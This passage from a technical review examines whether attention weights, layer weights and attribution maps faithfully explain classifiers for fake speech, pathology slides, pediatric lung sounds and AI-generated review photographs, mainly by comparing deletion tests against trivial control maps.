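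Every zeroed layer also still reached the classifier through the plain average, so the test measures a layer's importance within the attention path, not to the detector as a whole. Won acknowledges this and adds that neighbouring layers can make up for a missing one, so the lack of a correlation for synthetic speech may mean only that the test was not sensitive enough to find one. Won suggests removing neighbouring layers in blocks.

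Another problem is that the error rate measures whether decisions get better or worse, while faithfulness concerns whether they change. For synthetic speech, the attention path as a whole raises the error rate. If the layers with the most attention cause most of that increase, removing them should lower the error rate most, and a faithful map would then produce a negative correlation. Won attributes the result to the path's near-zero contribution, but removing the path changed the error rate almost as much for synthetic speech as for replayed speech. A more informative test would measure how far each recording's score moves when a layer is removed, regardless of whether the new score is more accurate.

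### Fixed weights on the layers of a speech model

Many speech systems use a simpler kind of pooling that learns one weight per layer and uses the same weights for every recording, as the brain-recording decoder does for its sensors. Researchers often take a large weight as a sign that the layer is useful for the task.

The learned weights may change when the network is retrained. Xiao and Vu (2026), in *Layer-Wise Decision Fusion for Fake Audio Detection Using XLS-R*, trained a fake-speech detector five times on the 25 layers of another pretrained speech network, changing only the random starting point. Each run put most of the weight on a few layers, but the layers differed between runs. The error rates on test data from the same collection were still similar, averaging 7.0% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Several layers probably contain enough information for the task,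 so which of them get the most weight depends on the random starting point.

Xiao and Vu got more consistent weights by giving each layer its own classifier and combining the classifiers' scores. Layers 4 to 8 and 18 to 21 then received high weights in every run, and the error rate on recordings collected from real-world sources fell from 11.0% to 7.5%.

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024) compared the learned weights with how well each layer does alone. It first had to account for differences in the scale of the layers' values. If one layer has values around 10 and a weight of 0.1, while another has values around 0.1 and a weight of 0.9, the first contributes about 1 and the second about 0.09. The large versions of three speech networks have very small values in their last layer, and that layer received an extremely large weight. In one of the three, wav2vec 2.0,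 the last layer contained no useful information, and its weight had apparently grown to make up for the small values.

After rescaling all the layers to a common size, the study trained a separate system on each odd-numbered layer and calculated the rank correlation between the layers' weights and their performance:

| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Removing background noise | 0.71 |
| Identifying the speaker | 0.49 |
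| Recognising speech sounds | 0.39 |
| Recognising emotion | 0.37 |
| Converting one voice into another | −0.69 |

Layers with larger weights tended to be more useful for removing noise, but this relationship was weak for three other tasks. For voice conversion, layers with larger weights tended to do worse on their own. For speaker identification, the layer with the largest weight was not the best one in either network examined. The study recommends testing layers individually instead of judging them by their weights.

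That is good advice for finding where information is, but the low correlations do not prove that the weights misrepresent which layers the trained system uses. A layer can do well alone and still get little weight because a neighbouring layer carries the same information. Finding out which layers the combined system depends on would require removing layers from it.

Results are also mixed for fake-speech detection. Serrano, Duroselle and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection via Layer Selection and Fusion*, trained detectors on six pretrained networks. In four, the best single layer was among or near those with large weights. In the other two, BEATs and XLS-R, late layers got large weights although middle layers worked best. They made this comparison by eye. They also chose the best layers by performance on unfamiliar kinds of fakes, but the weights came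 from training data on which the detectors made almost no errors, so favouring layers that generalise well would barely have reduced the training error.

*Investigating self-supervised learning for speech enhancement and separation* (2022) found that most networks gave more weight to their lower layers. This fits the results for separating two speakers, where deeper layers did worse in the one network tested layer by layer. For removing noise, however, that network's best layer was layer 12. The weights also depend on what comes after the pooling. *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (2023) found that larger classifiers made better use of several levels of the network, whereas with a linear classifier, two of the tasks used only layers above the ninth. A layer's weight therefore describes its role in one particular system and is a poor guide to what the layer contains.

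### One label for thousands of tissue patches

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which scanners turn into images too large for a network to process whole. Researchers cut each image into patches, often thousands, and train a network with a single label for the whole slide. This is *multiple-instance learning*, in which each patch is an instance and the slide is a bag. Attention pooling gives each patch a weight and uses the weights to merge the patches. Plotting each weight at its patch's position on the slide produces a heat map.

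A patch can get a large weight without supporting the diagnosis. Ordinary attention pooling uses one set of weights for all the possible diagnoses, so a patch's weight doesn't show which diagnoses the patch is evidence for and which it is evidence against.

#### Bags with known evidence

Chraki and colleagues tested attention on bags of handwritten digits, where they knew what each digit implied about the bag's label. In one task, the label depends on whether the bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. An 8 is evidence for "8 only" and "both", and against "9 only" and "neither". In the other task, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. A 4 counts as evidence only if the bag also contains a 3.

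Chraki and colleagues compared ordinary attention pooling with their own method, CAR-MIL, which trains two sets of attention weights for the same classifier. The main set makes the prediction. Training pushes the alternative set towards a different prediction while keeping it close to the main set, so the patches where the two sets differ should be the ones that matter for the decision. They interpret the main weights as evidence for the label and the alternative weights as evidence against it.

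The scores below measure how well each method ranks digits that carry evidence above digits that don't. A perfect ranking scores 100. The "both" columns average the scores for supporting and opposing evidence.

| Method | Consecutive digits, supporting | Consecutive digits, both | 8s and 9s, supporting | 8s and 9s, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 54.2 | 54.2 | 30.6 | 31.2 |
| Ordinary attention | 76.9 | 61.5 | 86.8 | 53.1 |
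| Ordinary network, one digit at a time | 78.5 | 78.5 | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| CAR-MIL | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 89.7 |

In the task with 8s and 9s, ordinary attention did as well as CAR-MIL at identifying supporting evidence. It did much worse when opposing evidence counted too, largely because Chraki and colleagues treated low attention as a sign of opposing evidence. An irrelevant digit, such as a 2, should also get low attention. If the last column of the results is a plain average of the supporting and opposing scores, ordinary attention scored only about 19 for opposing evidence, below the 32 for random weights.

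The third row is for the ordinary network when it receives each digit alone. With a linear classifier, this yields the sⱼ of the pooling formula. In the task with 8s and 9s, this method scored within two points of CAR-MIL without any new training. Much of the information missing from the attention weights was therefore already elsewhere in the ordinary network.

In the task with consecutive digits, CAR-MIL's attention was clearly better at matching the evidence. CAR-MIL was also better at the task itself, with an AUROC of 94.1 (out of 100) against 85.7 for ordinary attention pooling. Its attention may match the evidence better partly because the network had learned the rule better. As with the tetromino images, the scores for attention maps measure how well a map matches the location of the evidence, not how well it matches what the network depends on.

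#### Removing the patches with the most attention

Chraki and colleagues also ran a deletion test, removing patches from breast cancer slides that the networks had classified correctly. Confidence in the right answer fell smoothly with CAR-MIL, but with ordinary attention it fell at some points and rose at others. They take this as a sign that ordinary attention is less faithful.

Under the removal formula, confidence rises whenever the removed patch scores lower alone than the whole slide does, as item A did. The uneven curve is therefore good evidence that some patches with large weights did not support the diagnosis.

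The comparison with CAR-MIL is less fair, because Chraki and colleagues ranked its patches by the gap between its two sets of weights, not by the main attention weights. Their analysis shows that, for a linear classifier, training concentrates this gap on the patches whose attention most affects the prediction, which is close to what the removal test measures. Simply ranking patches by sⱼ would also have done well. With a linear classifier and two classes, removing the patches with the highest sⱼ first can never raise the score, because removing the highest value from a weighted average cannot increase it. It would be fairer to rank the ordinary network's patches by sⱼ, or to rank CAR-MIL's by its main attention alone.

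#### Where ordinary attention works

Ordinary attention can be a good guide when the evidence is concentrated in one kind of tissue. The lymph-node slides in CAMELYON16 are labelled by whether they contain cancer, and experts have outlined the tumours. Chraki and colleagues found that ordinary attention scored 93.2 at ranking tumour patches above the rest, while two versions of CAR-MIL scored 94.8 and 91.7.

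TransMIL, a network that combines information across patches before pooling, had a nearly perfect AUROC of 99.9 for whole slides, but its attention map scored only 28.2 for locating tumours. This is probably because the vector for a patch of healthy tissue can then contain information about a tumour elsewhere on the slide.

*Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology* (2024) planted false clues by altering patches in ways that correlated with the slide's label. The attention maps generally highlighted the relevant regions, but their reliability depended on the type and number of clues. *Is Attention Interpretation?*, which also tested attention on artificial datasets, recommends combining several trained models to guard against the weaknesses of any single one.

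#### Positions that the network may ignore

Ordinary attention pooling computes a sum over patches, which is the same in any order, and it has no information about where each patch came from. A heat map can still suggest that the network uses the arrangement of the tissue, because it shows the patches in their places. If high weights form a ring around a gland, a pathologist may suppose that the network has recognised the gland's shape.

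Some newer networks receive the position of each patch. In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, Li and Su (2026) kept every patch but shuffled the positions, and the accuracy of several networks on breast cancer slides hardly changed. This does not prove that the networks ignore position, because individual predictions can change while accuracy stays the same. A controlled experiment supports that interpretation, however. Li and Su made bags of digits in which the label depended only on whether five digits formed a compact group. TransMIL had an AUROC of 0.53 on this task, close to guessing, although it reached 0.995 when the label depended on whether the bag contained a 9. A network that Li and Su designed to learn the arrangement separately reached 0.99 on both tasks.

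### Lung sounds with marked events

Physicians' marks on medical recordings can provide a reference for where the evidence is. Akbasli and Serin (2026), in *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds*, used recordings from 736 children in which physicians had marked the start, end and type of 19,693 sounds, both normal breaths and abnormal sounds such as crackles and wheezes. The network distinguished normal from abnormal sounds with an AUROC of 0.95 on children it had not been trained on.

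The network receives a two-second clip as a spectrogram, an image with time on one axis and frequency on the other, and divides it into 96 patches. It pools the patches by attention into 1,024 numbers and joins these to 512 numbers that bypass the pooling, so a patch that gets almost no attention can still affect the diagnosis, as a layer could in Won's detector. For this reason, Akbasli and Serin present the pooling weights only as a description and did not compare them with the physicians' marks.

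They made occlusion maps by replacing one patch at a time with the clip's median value. They compared these maps with integrated gradients and with occlusion maps of a network whose final classifier had random weights.

| Measure | Normal or abnormal | Type of sound |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the occlusion map inside the marked sound | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Share of the clip that the marked sound fills | 0.70 | 0.63 |
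| Correlation with integrated gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Correlation with the map after randomising the classifier | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Deletion score, in the map's order (lower is better) | 0.605 | 0.507 |
| Deletion score, in random order | 0.719 | 0.688 |

The maps place slightly more of their importance inside the marked sound than an even spread would. This is weak evidence of localisation, because the researchers had cut out each sound along the physicians' marks, placed it in the middle of the clip and surrounded it with faint noise. A single spot drawn in the middle of every clip, without using the network, would fall entirely inside the marked sound and score higher than the occlusion maps. Akbasli and Serin sensibly do not claim that the maps locate the abnormal sound.

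The deletion scores show that the output depends on the patches the maps highlight, which is expected because occlusion and deletion are nearly the same operation. But the two kinds of map hardly agree. On average, for abnormal sounds, both occlusion and the pooling weights highlight low frequencies near the middle of the clip, while integrated gradients concentrates on single patches. When the task was to tell normal from abnormal sounds, the occlusion maps were more similar to occlusion maps from the network with a random classifier than to the integrated gradients maps. Akbasli and Serin advise caution in reading any individual map.

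Unexpectedly, 68% of the occlusion map for normal sounds lay above about 1,780 Hz, where the researchers' filter had left almost nothing. When they trained a new network without those frequencies, its AUROC was 0.969, compared with 0.967 for the original. They conclude that the network uses these frequencies but does not need them. However, as with remove-and-retrain, this tests a new network rather than the original.

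The result can also depend on how researchers count a match between attention and annotators' marks. *Physiologically Informed Digital Auscultation for Pneumonia Detection in Long-term Care Residents* (2026) compares a network's attention over time with sounds that four annotators marked, and counts a sound as attended if any part of it overlaps a highlighted moment. Under this rule, every sound would count as attended if the map highlighted the whole recording.

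## A detector of AI-generated photographs: pooling attributions against trivial controls

A spot drawn in the middle of every lung-sound clip would have located the marked sounds better than the network's occlusion maps did. Such a spot is a trivial control, a map made without using the network. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, accept an attribution map as an explanation only if it beats such controls. Their detector judges whether a photograph attached to an online product review is real or AI-generated. Marketplaces approve refunds based on these photographs, so a customer whose claim is rejected may reasonably ask to see the evidence.

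### A detector that had learned file formats

Kuturin and colleagues collected 169,751 real review photographs and made 16,776 images with ten AI generators. The real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEG files. Their strongest detector had a PR-AUC of 0.9999 on products absent from the training data. PR-AUC measures how well a detector ranks generated images above real ones, and random guessing would score about 0.09 here. When the researchers re-encoded the generated test images as WebP, the score fell to 0.7254, so the detector had relied heavily on the file format.

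This kind of shortcut was already known. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) found that compressing uncompressed real photographs affected whether detectors classified them as real. In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) produced the shortcut deliberately. Compression pushed a detector's scores towards "real" when they had compressed only the real training images, and towards "fake" when they had compressed only the generated ones.

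Kuturin and colleagues first tried re-encoding only the generated images before training. The new detector scored 0.9976 on test images treated the same way, but it caught only 24.7% of the generated images in their original files, apparently because it had learned to recognise the re-encoding. They then gave both classes the same final encoding, which raised the average PR-AUC on original files from 0.680 to 0.892. This did not fully fix the problem. When they saved 3,000 test images in eight different ways, the detector's classification changed at least once for a third of them.

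They tested attribution maps on both repaired versions, the *first-fix* detector and the *selected* detector. Of 368 edits in which an AI tool inserted an object into a real photograph or repainted an area of it, the first-fix detector flagged 19 and the selected detector flagged 142.

### Two scores from the pooling layer

Both versions use the same encoder, an image network from *Perception Encoder* (2025) pretrained by matching pictures with text. The encoder turns a photograph into one vector per patch and merges the vectors by attention pooling. A small network, the head, then computes a score from the pooled vector and 44 measurements of fine pixel texture. Kuturin and colleagues kept the encoder's weights fixed and trained only the head to detect AI images, so the pooling weights reflect the encoder's earlier training.

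The pooled vector is a sum of contributions from the patches,

Z = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

where cⱼ is the vector of patch j multiplied by its attention weight. A large weight need not mean a large contribution, as *Contribution Weights* (2026) also stresses, so *pooling decomposition* scores each patch by

rⱼ = cⱼ · g,

where g is the gradient of the detector's score F with respect to Z.

The contributions cⱼ always add up to Z, so the method is exact for the pooled vector. With a linear head, the patch scores would also add up to F. But the real head is non-linear, and its gradient describes only small changes around the current Z, while removing a patch can change Z a lot.

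Suppose Z is a single number and the head computes the detector's score as F = min(Z, 1), which stops rising once Z reaches 1. Two patches contribute 1.5 and 0.5, so Z = 2 and F = 1. The gradient there is zero, so pooling decomposition gives both patches an attribution of zero. But removing the first patch would lower Z to 0.5 and halve the detector's score.

*Pooling occlusion* measures this fall directly by removing one patch at a time inside the pooling layer and running the real head on the result. In the example, it gives the first patch 0.5 and the second 0, since Z stays above 1 without the second. It can still miss evidence that appears twice, because if both patches contributed 1.2, removing either one would not change the head's output.

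Both methods reuse the encoder's output, so a map takes less than 0.2 seconds. Ordinary occlusion takes 45 seconds because it reruns the whole detector for every blurred patch.

Neither method can trace what happens before the pooling, when information from one patch can spread to the vectors of others, as in TransMIL. Both maps also omit the contribution of the 44 texture measurements, which bypass the pooling. It is unclear how much this omission matters, because adding the measurements raised PR-AUC by 0.0009 in one test of the selected recipe and by 0.036 in another, on original files.

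### The acceptance rule

Kuturin and colleagues use a deletion test that blurs regions of a photograph in steps and averages the fall in the detector's score over those steps. They run the test on each photograph with the map and with a control, then subtract the control's result from the map's. A positive difference, or advantage, means that blurring what the map highlights lowers the score more than blurring what the control selects. Using the same photograph for both matters because some photographs lose most of their score no matter which regions are blurred.

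They resample the photographs 2,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval for the average advantage. A map passes only if the whole interval lies above zero. They consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

The three controls are random noise, a blob in the centre and an edge filter. Under the rule, a map must beat the best of them, which Kuturin and colleagues take to be random noise for the deletion test. This is right for fully generated images, where the blob and the edge filter did worse than random noise. On edited photographs, however, the blob did slightly better than random noise on average, so it may be the harder control to beat.

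### The same maps on two detectors

On the first-fix detector, no map passed for the 100 edited photographs, 96 of which the detector had labelled as real. On 60 fully generated images, two of 13 methods passed, including pooling decomposition. Kuturin and colleagues note that chance alone could produce about two passes in their 26 tests.

On the selected detector, 12 of 17 maps passed for the 200 edited photographs and eight passed for the 60 generated images. The 17 include the blob and the edge filter, which both failed, so 12 of the 15 actual attribution methods passed for edited photographs. Both pooling methods passed for both kinds of image.

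The table gives each map's advantage over the random map, with its 95% interval. The last column measures how well the map ranks pixels in the edited area above other pixels, where 1 is perfect.

| Map | Advantage, edited photographs | Advantage, generated images | Overlap with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | – | 0.170 |
| Centred blob | +0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) | 0.462 |
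| Edge filter | +0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | +0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | +0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | +0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) | 0.360 |
| Raw attention | +0.065 (0.032 to 0.103) | −0.032 (−0.073 to 0.004) | 0.387 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) | 0.112 |
| Pooling decomposition | +0.045 (0.019 to 0.073) | +0.052 (0.024 to 0.085) | 0.138 |
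| Pooling occlusion | +0.064 (0.035 to 0.101) | +0.066 (0.042 to 0.093) | 0.174 |
| Region ensemble | +0.155 (0.124 to 0.193) | +0.059 (0.026 to 0.089) | 0.466 |

Raw attention, the same method as last-layer attention in the breast MRI study, passed only on edited photographs. Kuturin and colleagues designed the region ensemble, which combines three maps and scores connected areas of similar pixels instead of square patches.

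Occlusion did very well on both kinds of image, but it has an advantage because, like the test, it works by blurring. Grad-CAM failed on both and was reliably worse than random on generated images, although it had been one of the two best methods on the breast MRI classifier's deletion test. The two closely related methods in the study also failed.

The pooling methods pass only weakly on edited photographs. Pooling decomposition's average advantage is 0.045, barely above the blob's 0.037. The study does not compare the two directly, but the blob's results vary so widely that the difference would probably not be significant. The pass is more convincing on generated images, where the random map is the best control.

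The intervals for edited photographs are also somewhat too narrow, because Kuturin and colleagues resampled the photographs as if they were independent, when many share a background. In a related analysis of overlap scores, resampling whole scenes widened the intervals by 5% to 64%. If the deletion intervals widened by as much, all 12 maps would still pass, though pooling decomposition would only just pass.

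#### A map that ignores the trained head

Attention rollout came third on both kinds of image, behind occlusion and RISE. But rollout only combines the encoder's attention weights and doesn't use the head. Both detectors have the same encoder, so rollout produces the same map for both, and would still produce it if the head's weights were random. It would therefore completely fail the randomisation test for the head.

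A map can thus pass the deletion test without containing anything the detector learned about AI images. Rollout may mark the parts of a photograph that most affect the encoder's output, in which case blurring them would change almost any score computed from that output. Rollout is therefore a much harder control to beat than random noise. Only occlusion and RISE had higher averages than rollout on both kinds of image, while both pooling methods, which do use the head, had lower ones.

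#### Why nothing passed on the first-fix detector

The comparison by Kuturin and colleagues supports the claim that whether this test can distinguish between attribution maps depends on the detector. It does not support their broader conclusion that a ranking of attribution methods is a property of the detector. Attention rollout had a larger average advantage on the first-fix detector (0.24) than on the selected one (0.159). It failed on the first-fix detector because its interval there, from −0.04 to 0.56, was more than eight times as wide. Testing half as many photographs would explain only a small part of the difference in width.

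The scaling of the test may explain more. The protocol divides each fall in the score by the difference between the scores of the intact and the fully blurred photograph. If full blurring takes the score from 5 to −5, a fall of 0.1 counts as 0.01. If the detector scores the photograph as clearly real, and full blurring only takes the score from −8.0 to −8.2, the same fall counts as 0.5. Kuturin and colleagues flag extreme cases, but milder ones could still add a lot of noise.

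Such a saturated output also affects RISE, which relies on random masks. On the first-fix detector, RISE found no positive evidence in any of the 96 photographs labelled real. On the selected detector, only five of its 200 maps had any positive scores, although the detector had flagged 75 of the photographs. A map with only negative scores can still rank the patches, so RISE scored best in the deletion test on edited photographs. But its overlap with the edits was measured from only those five maps.

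*EviDet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a map's success depends on the model. Its detector also pools patches with learned weights. Training rewards the detector when keeping the highlighted patches preserves the "fake" verdict and removing them weakens it. The researchers then compared several maps on the trained detector, removing the same number of patches from its internal features for each map. Removing patches selected using an attention map lowered the probability of "fake" by 0.505, compared with 0.176 for Grad-CAM and 0.054 for random patches.

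Zhang and colleagues then took the learned map from a version trained without those rewards and tested it on the finished detector. Removing the patches it marked lowered the probability by only 0.040. But a map of this kind worked on a detector trained the same way as its own, where removing the top half of the patches lowered the probability by 0.710, against 0.054 for random ones. Removing patches chosen by the finished detector's own map lowered it most, by 0.788, though this proves little because training had optimised the map for almost exactly this test.

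### Maps that pass the test but miss the edit

In the selected detector's results, whether a map passes the deletion test has little to do with whether it marks the edit in a flagged photograph, as most people would expect a good map to do. Pooling decomposition passes for both kinds of image, but its overlap with the edited area is 0.138, below the random map's 0.170. The centred blob fails the test but has an overlap of 0.462, almost the same as the region ensemble's 0.466.

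The blob does well because large edits nearly always cover the centre. For edits covering more than 35% of the photograph, the blob's overlap was 0.925 and the region ensemble's was 0.743. For edits covering 1% to 5%, the ensemble did better, with an overlap of 0.336 against the blob's 0.290. In a larger run on the first-fix detector, the ensemble also beat the blob on small edits, by 0.098 (0.026 to 0.169).

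Attributions can overlap well with the edits even if the detector does not notice them. Kuturin and colleagues ran the same version of the region ensemble on both detectors, using all 368 edited photographs. Its overlap was 0.471 on the first-fix detector, which flagged 19 of the photographs, and 0.486 on the selected one, which flagged 142. Much of the overlap probably comes from the method itself, because it divides the photograph along object boundaries and the edits are often whole objects. A moderator who saw the edited object highlighted could easily believe that the detector had found the edit when it had labelled the photograph real.

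When Kuturin and colleagues scored every undetected edit as zero, the ensemble's overlap on the 200 photographs fell from 0.466 to 0.200, and the blob's fell to 0.175. They would show moderators the ensemble's map, but they sensibly describe it as a way to locate edits, not as an explanation.

Other work on AI-image detectors has measured only plausibility. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, asked 100 people to click on signs of AI generation in 52 images and compared the clicks with the maps of 16 attribution methods. They did not test faithfulness because, they said, the papers introducing the methods had already established it. But Grad-CAM's contrasting results on breast scans and review photographs show that a method found faithful on one network may not be faithful on another.

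### What an edit mask leaves out

A faithful map can also overlap little with the mask because the mask is wrong. The masks mark the area that someone asked the editing tool to change, and the tool may change more. Kuturin and colleagues compared each edited photograph with the original and measured the share of the changed area outside the mask. The median was 34.5% for one tool, 1.1% for another and 0.2% for a third. In 37 of the 368 photographs, more of the change lay outside the mask than inside. Kuturin and colleagues had planned to include masks of the actual changes, but the finished collection lacks them.

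*DiffusionPrint* (2026) explains that many editing tools rebuild the whole picture, which slightly alters every pixel, even outside the edited region. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) found that detectors often rely on this trace. One detector was right 94.9% of the time from the background alone but only 74.7% from the edited region alone. A faithful map for that detector would mostly highlight pixels outside the mask. A detector might also compare an edited object's texture with that of its surroundings, which would give the surroundings much the same role as age in the clinic example.

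Comparing the photographs before and after the edit doesn't yield a perfect mask either. *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (2026) describes a case where an instruction to replace a bus with a taxi also altered shadows, reflections and other parts of the scene. *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization* (2026) proposes a third category for pixels that changed outside the mask and gives them an adjustable weight in the score. This makes the score fairer to maps that mark real side effects of an edit, but a changed pixel may still not influence the detector.

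Low overlap is therefore weak evidence against pooling decomposition. The evidence would be stronger if the map also missed the areas that had changed in photographs the detector flagged.

### Blur or the mean colour

The acceptance rule also asks for more than one way of deleting a region, but the main comparison used only blur. Kuturin and colleagues tried a second way on the first-fix detector, replacing regions with the mean colour. The average advantage over the random map changed sign for all three region methods and for two of the controls:

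| Map | Blur | Mean colour |
|---|---|---|
| Single regions | −0.755 | +2.359 |
| Compact regions | −1.055 | +0.781 |
| Region ensemble | −0.835 | +1.798 |
| Centred blob | −0.761 | +1.412 |
| Edge filter | +0.204 | −0.659 |

The evidence for the reversal is weak, because every map's interval includes zero under both replacements. A few photographs also dominate the averages. With the mean colour as the replacement, the single-region map had an average advantage of +2.359, but its median was −0.077 and it beat the random map on only 53 of 120 photographs. The centred blob gained almost as much from the change as the region methods, although it contains no information about the detector.

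Still, as with the breast scans, the replacement affects the result. Of the two used here, blur removes fine texture but keeps the broad colours, while a flat patch of mean colour removes both and adds a sharp border. A detector of AI images may well respond to fine texture, and perhaps to artificial smoothness too. Kuturin and colleagues point out that a generative model, which would fill the gap more realistically, can't be used here because it would insert the traces that the detector is meant to find.

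They did not repeat the mean-colour test on the selected detector, so by their own rule none of the 12 maps has fully passed yet. The missing test matters most for occlusion and the region methods, because both their maps and the test they passed rely on blur. The pooling methods do not use blur, so their smaller advantages do not come from sharing an operation with the test.
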